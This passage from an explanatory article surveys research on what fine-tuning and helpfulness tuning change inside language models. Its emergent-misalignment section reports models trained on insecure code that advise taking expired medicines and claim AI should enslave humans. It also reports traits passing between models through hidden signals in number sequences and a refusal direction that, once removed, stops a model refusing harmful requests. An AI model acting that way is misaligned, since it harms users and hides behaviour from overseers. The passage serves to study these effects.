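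The results were similar for codenames of simple functions. GPT-3.5 learned from separate examples, such as f(19) = 6, to write a definition of the function (divide by 3 and round down). It could often recover functions with unfamiliar constants, such as x + 883, but was less reliable with more complicated formulas. Another task tested whether it could learn how biased a coin was from individual flips. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities that 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave to these two answers were enough to identify which coin 22 of them had been trained on.

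Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what changes inside a model during this sort of training. They fine-tuned Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, by training a small add-on to one layer. In one task, the model learned to prefer safe options to risky ones. The researchers recorded what the add-on contributed to the layer's activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. All 40 contributions lay along almost the same line. The add-on had essentially learned to push the activations in one direction, which made words such as "cautious" and "lowering" more likely, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

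Training a single direction from scratch worked at least as well as the add-on, including for the hidden cities. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept and that fine-tuning only steers the model towards it. If so, steering a codename towards Paris would also give it the model's existing associations with Paris, which would explain how the training could affect questions about food.

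Their results for cities and functions don't fit this explanation perfectly. If the learned direction simply replaced the codename with the concept, it should resemble the difference between the activations for the two. For the functions they compared, it barely did, and different training runs produced rather different directions, so several directions can evidently have the same effect. The results also depended on which parts of the model they trained. When the add-on could change every layer, the model almost never identified the city or function, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely.

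### In the prompt or in the parameters

Models can fail with information in the prompt and succeed with it in training, or the other way round.

| New information | In the prompt | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, with the question in reverse order | GPT-4 answers easily | GPT-3 scores about 0% |
| Distances to a hidden city | GPT-3.5 essentially fails | GPT-3.5 names the city 56% of the time |

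If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, attention can find the film and copy the name next to it. Fine-tuning on that sentence creates a link that works only from the name to the film. In the hidden city experiment, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt and didn't let the model write out any reasoning, so it would have had to combine the distances in a single pass. Fine-tuning spreads this work over thousands of small updates, each of which presumably moves the codename towards a place that fits the distances better.

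How a model generalises also depends on what it already represents. A pretrained model already represents the country, cuisine and location of Paris, but has no such information about Daphne Barrington. Existing representations may also explain why the models that learned functions could work out an input from an output, even though they were trained only to produce outputs from inputs. Treutlein and colleagues think the models used what they had already learned about inverting functions.

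A model may also form a representation from the prompt and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long random walk in which each word was next to the one before it. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. To see whether the activations reflected the grid, they calculated

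$$D = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert_2,\ \lVert G_i-G_j\rVert_1\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ and $G_i$ is its position on the grid. The second distance counts steps, so words in row 1, column 1 and row 3, column 2 are three steps apart. As the walk went on, words that were close on the grid generally became close in the activations too.

The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply and the models' activations represented the grid at least as well. This is consistent with the finding by Balcells and colleagues that models use belief states learned from the prompt, because the models in that experiment only had to predict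 the next letter in a sequence.

Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. On a four-by-four grid, the models applied one-step and two-step rules correctly about 40% of the time. For one-step rules, picking any neighbour from the walk would give 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so learning the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The activations for the same words reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

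Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost all the grid problems when given the coordinates. Later models may be able to solve them without the coordinates.

### Learning about zero

A new concept is harder to learn than a new fact about a familiar one. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether knowing a language helps a model learn the number zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20. The test problems used zero as a number, as in 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 or 3 − 3 = 0.

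The researchers first pretrained some of the models on ordinary web text. To keep arithmetic out of this text, they turned most numerals into words and removed any text that still contained mathematical symbols. None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without this pretraining, and neither did two open models with a billion parameters.

Pretraining on language did help once the training data included examples of zero. With 64 of them among the 10,000 sums, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a model without pretraining to reach the same accuracy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that language ability supports this kind of generalisation, but the comparison model started from random parameters, so the benefit could also come from pretraining of any kind. The experiment doesn't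 show whether the model connected the new symbol with words like "nothing".

The models had learned to write the symbol 0 but had hardly ever needed to read it. That doesn't fully explain their trouble with zero, because the same was true of the other digits when the researchers left them out in turn, and the model did much better with digits from the middle of the range. Zero and nine were the hardest, or zero and seven in base 8. The vectors for the middle digits also resembled those of more of the other digits, so the model may have been filling a gap between familiar numbers, which it can't do for a number at the end of the range. That would be a more limited ability than understanding what a number is.

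### The same loss with different results

How far new information spreads also depends on chance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data. Each model then learned a new task, calculating the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

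The models' pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, and the models typically got 89% of the angles right within a group. On the mixed problems, their scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park also trained models on data that never related the two groups, so those models had no reliable way to combine the groups. The best of them scored 0.20 on the mixed problems. Of the 278 ordinary models, 216 scored about 0.20 or lower.

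One test of whether the internal map caused the difference was to give models the cities' true coordinates as an extra input. This raised the average score on mixed problems from 0.17 to 0.90, while coordinates assigned to the wrong cities had no effect. Training two of the poor models to copy the activations of one of the best raised their scores to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy its predictions instead left them at the bottom, at about 0.07, even though their outputs became more like those of the good model.

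So models that predict almost equally well can have internal maps that differ greatly in how useful they are for a new task. The same training produced a map that transferred in some runs but not in most, which makes it harder to make general claims about what next-token training produces. Yang and Park couldn't identify which property of the good maps made them transfer.

The differences were smaller in actual language models. Yang and Park taught ten versions of Pythia-160M which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For 160 of the people, the model had to combine the two facts itself to name the country, and the ten versions scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Copying activations from a better version raised the worst version's score from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when it was only kept close to its own original activations. It is unknown whether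 this kind of luck matters in much larger models.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Training a model on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, which they first reported in 2025 and call *emergent misalignment*, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% were.

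The flawed code alone doesn't explain why the model became broadly misaligned, because the same answers didn't have that effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. So the model seems to have picked up what the code implied about its author's intentions. Word counts in the code can't easily explain the difference, since the code was identical in both cases. Base models showed the effect as well, so the association between sabotaging someone's code and other bad behaviour doesn't depend on training as an assistant.

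The misalignment spreads in a way that resembles the steering Wang and colleagues found. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes experiments in which a single direction in the activations controlled the misalignment. Adding this direction to a normal assistant caused up to 50% of its responses to be misaligned, and removing it from misaligned models restored normal behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice end up with nearly the same direction. The researchers who found this argue that a broad change is easier to learn than one limited to the task.

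Fine-tuning may leave a model's existing features mostly intact. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of a Llama model's answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's activations along a direction for honesty that they had found in the original model. Two versions of this method reduced the share to 24.2% and 20.8%, so the direction still made the fine-tuned model's answers less misaligned, though it didn't fully reverse the effect of the training.

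When training on one task changes a model's answers on many others, this is good evidence that the model uses the same features for those tasks, but poor evidence that its generalisations are right. City 50337 was Paris, so a model that connected it with French food had learned something true. But when a model trained on insecure code outputs the claim that AI should enslave humans, the claim doesn't follow from the code. The model could give this answer because characters in its training text who are hostile in one way tend to be hostile in others. This association is more general than a memorised sentence and sometimes helps predict text, but it is a bad guide to what an assistant should do.

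In some cases the spread doesn't seem to depend on meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. As Yang and Park describe the research, traits pass between models this way only if both started from the same base model. If the numbers' meaning conveyed the trait, a model built from a different base model should have acquired it too.

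## What helpfulness tuning changes

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of flawed code can change a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. Developers tune assistants on far more examples, so an assistant's behaviour may be a poor guide to what next-token training alone produced. Helpfulness tuning might create new abilities, select among those the base model already had, or change little more than style.

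### What each step rewards

The supervised step uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually counts only the tokens of the example answer and trains the model to imitate them one at a time. The loss gives a token that sets the tone the same weight as one that states a fact, and it doesn't compare better answers with worse ones.

The preference step adds that comparison. In the older method, developers fit a reward function $r$ that gives each complete answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

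$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 2 means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Developers then train the model to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. Both averages are over answers that this model generates. The first term is their average score. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, usually the result of the supervised step and not the raw base model. This term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model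 could drift towards strange text that scores well only because the reward function is imperfect.

If the model could satisfy this objective perfectly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the frozen copy gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and their scores are 0 and 2 respectively. The preference step raises the helpful answer's probability to 45% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.5$. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score, so in theory the preference step can only select among answers the frozen copy could already give.

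In practice, there is no sharp distinction between selecting and creating. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference in score would make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain, and a user would reasonably call that a new ability. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change its answers to others.

Direct preference optimization aims at the same objective without a separate reward function. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

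$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the frozen copy. Only this relative change affects the loss, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely.

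### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples and found that it followed instructions well. (The OLMo 2 collection of prompts is more than 800 times as large.) They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

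Lin and colleagues supported this by comparing token predictions before and after tuning. The tuned model writes an answer, and researchers check how highly the base model ranks each token given the same preceding text. If the answer is "Great question! The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen", the base model would probably also rank "Copenhagen" first, but not "Great". According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), research of this kind has found that the changes concentrate in the first tokens of an answer and in tokens that mark style. Lin and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and no tuning.

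The token comparison probably makes tuning look more superficial than it is. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from the tuned model's earlier words. If those words set out a sensible method, the base model may continue it correctly, even if it would rarely have started that way. A single changed token can also matter a great deal, for instance when "Yes" becomes "No".

The small number of examples is better evidence, but it depends on the task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite two critiques, by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Nathan Lambert, which point out that on many tasks performance levels off only after a lot of tuning. To make the dispute more precise, they define how much information a task still requires once the model is available:

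$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's parameters $\theta$, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it needs. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$. On this reading, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes $C$ small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program.

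Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that do. They tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes performed strongly on some of these tasks. But reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After tuning, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

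This supports the idea that most of the information comes from pretraining, but not that tuning changes only the format. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a program of several gigabytes could replace a large part of it. Shorter programs for the base models may exist, since the search gives only upper limits on their length.

Other studies disagree about whether tuning can teach a model something new. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite one in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Yang and Park describe a case where tuning failed. They took models whose pretraining had never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, and fine-tuned them on exactly those relations.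 The models' two internal maps blurred together without forming a single map, and none of 25 runs did better on the new angle task than models without a usable joint map. These were tiny models, but the result suggests that a model can be trained on the right facts and still not organise them usefully.

### Internal states before and after tuning

If tuning mostly selects from what the base model learned, an assistant should still use the base model's representations. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a few other models.

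The researchers first looked for where each model keeps its facts. They gave the model a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced the activations at one layer and token with those from a true statement about Paris. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carried some of the relevant knowledge. The maps of these locations for the base and tuned Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. These correlations slightly overstate the match, because the researchers set the lower half of the scale to zero, which makes large areas identical. On some sets, individual locations differed by as much as half the scale.

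They then moved activations between the two models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. So the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also formed some that the base model can't use.

Du and colleagues found a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. They found a direction for refusal the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The table compares how well each model's directions worked on the fully tuned Llama model.

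| Test on the tuned model | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Classify statements about cities as true or false | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Reverse its true-or-false answers about cities (1 is a complete reversal) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Make it refuse harmless requests (normally 0%) | 100% refused | 8% refused |
| Stop it refusing harmful requests (normally 98%) | 1% refused | 95% refused |

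The direction for truthfulness transfers almost perfectly from the base model to the tuned one, but the direction for refusal doesn't. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction, though their figures complicate this slightly. In a Llama model that had been through only the supervised step, the base model's refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may have captured harmful content more than any decision to refuse.

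Tuned models also tend to be more confident than base models. Du and colleagues studied *entropy neurons*, which spread out or concentrate a model's probabilities without changing which token is most likely. These neurons were largely the same before and after tuning, so something else must cause the extra confidence. They didn't examine instruction following, which tuning is mainly meant to improve.

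In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked internal directions that make the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 act evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous throughout its training. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so they had it continue stories about a character called Alex, who had the trait in some stories and not in others. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour was still weak at the end.

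Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still produced the traits. The early directions had a similarity of about 0.3 to their final versions, where 1 means identical. This is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added the same directions after each stage of tuning to see which stage reduced their effects. Supervised tuning weakened only the effect of the impolite direction. Preference tuning weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added little. Neither supervised nor preference tuning removed the underlying directions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that probes detect emotions as well in base models as in tuned ones, although tuning rearranges the geometry.

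Some features seem to be new. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. These new features often relate to an assistant's work, such as refusing requests, responding to false information or recognising the markers of a conversation. The true share may be higher, because features left over from pretraining could be easier for researchers to interpret and therefore to find.

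### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation for this pattern. To predict what a character in a story does next, a base model has to represent what the character believes and wants. During pretraining, it learns to simulate a vast number of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Tuning then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. They call this the *persona selection model* and acknowledge that many others proposed the idea earlier.

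In its strictest form, the theory treats every training example as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves a certain security flaw in 1% of programs and a saboteur in 90%. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the saboteur's probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both would have included it, so the probabilities wouldn't change. This fits the finding that training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned only when nobody requested the code.

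Other evidence is more direct. A model trained on sentences such as "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" responded in German when told to act as Pangolin, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on stories about human characters can shift the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues also describe a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in tuned models. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

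One experiment is evidence that a tuned model is no longer purely a simulator. In the prompt, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The prompt ended in the user's turn, just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. The coin has nothing to do with the Assistant's character, so tuning must have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines.

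Marks and colleagues describe several views of what else might be going on:

- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters.
- On the *router* view, tuning adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The assistant would then mislead users even though no character was lying.

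The coin result doesn't show whether the network itself acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

The theory is also rather hard to refute. When an assistant claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited ability to portray the character. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit almost any unhumanlike error. "Selection" may also be the wrong word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that tuning assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could produce a combination of traits that no single character in the training text had.

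Applied to abilities, the theory explains why tuning can improve a model's answers without teaching it anything. A base model that continues a weak student's homework should make mistakes, just as Karvonen's chess network played worse after random opening moves. Changing the character could help the model make better use of what it already represents, but it couldn't supply a missing method of calculation.

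### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), accounts for much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches new reasoning. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained directly with RLVR, which keeps the effects of helpfulness tuning out of the result.

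Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$, 256 attempts include at least one success 99.4% of the time. A hypothetical test with two problems shows how training could raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

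| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On a difficult competition exam, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve.

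A base model might reach some of these answers by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They got similar results in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones.

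Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the last step of this argument. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. The total could therefore fall despite real gains.

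Researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They also developed a method that focuses on problems the model rarely or never solves.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
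| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| A standard RLVR method | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| The new method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Their objection to the inference from pass@256 is sound, but their evidence for new abilities is weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain there is three problems, and on two other benchmarks the new method only matched the base model at 256 attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would also fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so failing them all doesn't prove that the ability was missing.

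Chen and colleagues also raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct attempt to reward, this training can only make the wrong attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. That seems unlikely to teach the model an entirely new method, so this gain may also come from selecting among methods the model already had.

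Studies of what RLVR changes internally also conflict. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves a model's final predictions without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper treats these features as new, but they could have existed all along and only later become useful for reasoning.

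Yue and colleagues found a clearer gain from *distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation uses the same next-token loss as the supervised step of helpfulness tuning. Training with that loss can evidently teach a model more than style if the example answers contain methods it rarely or never uses.

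All of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs by the standards of the leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Marks and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably can teach new abilities, and they expect tuned models to resemble their base models less as developers spend more on this stage.
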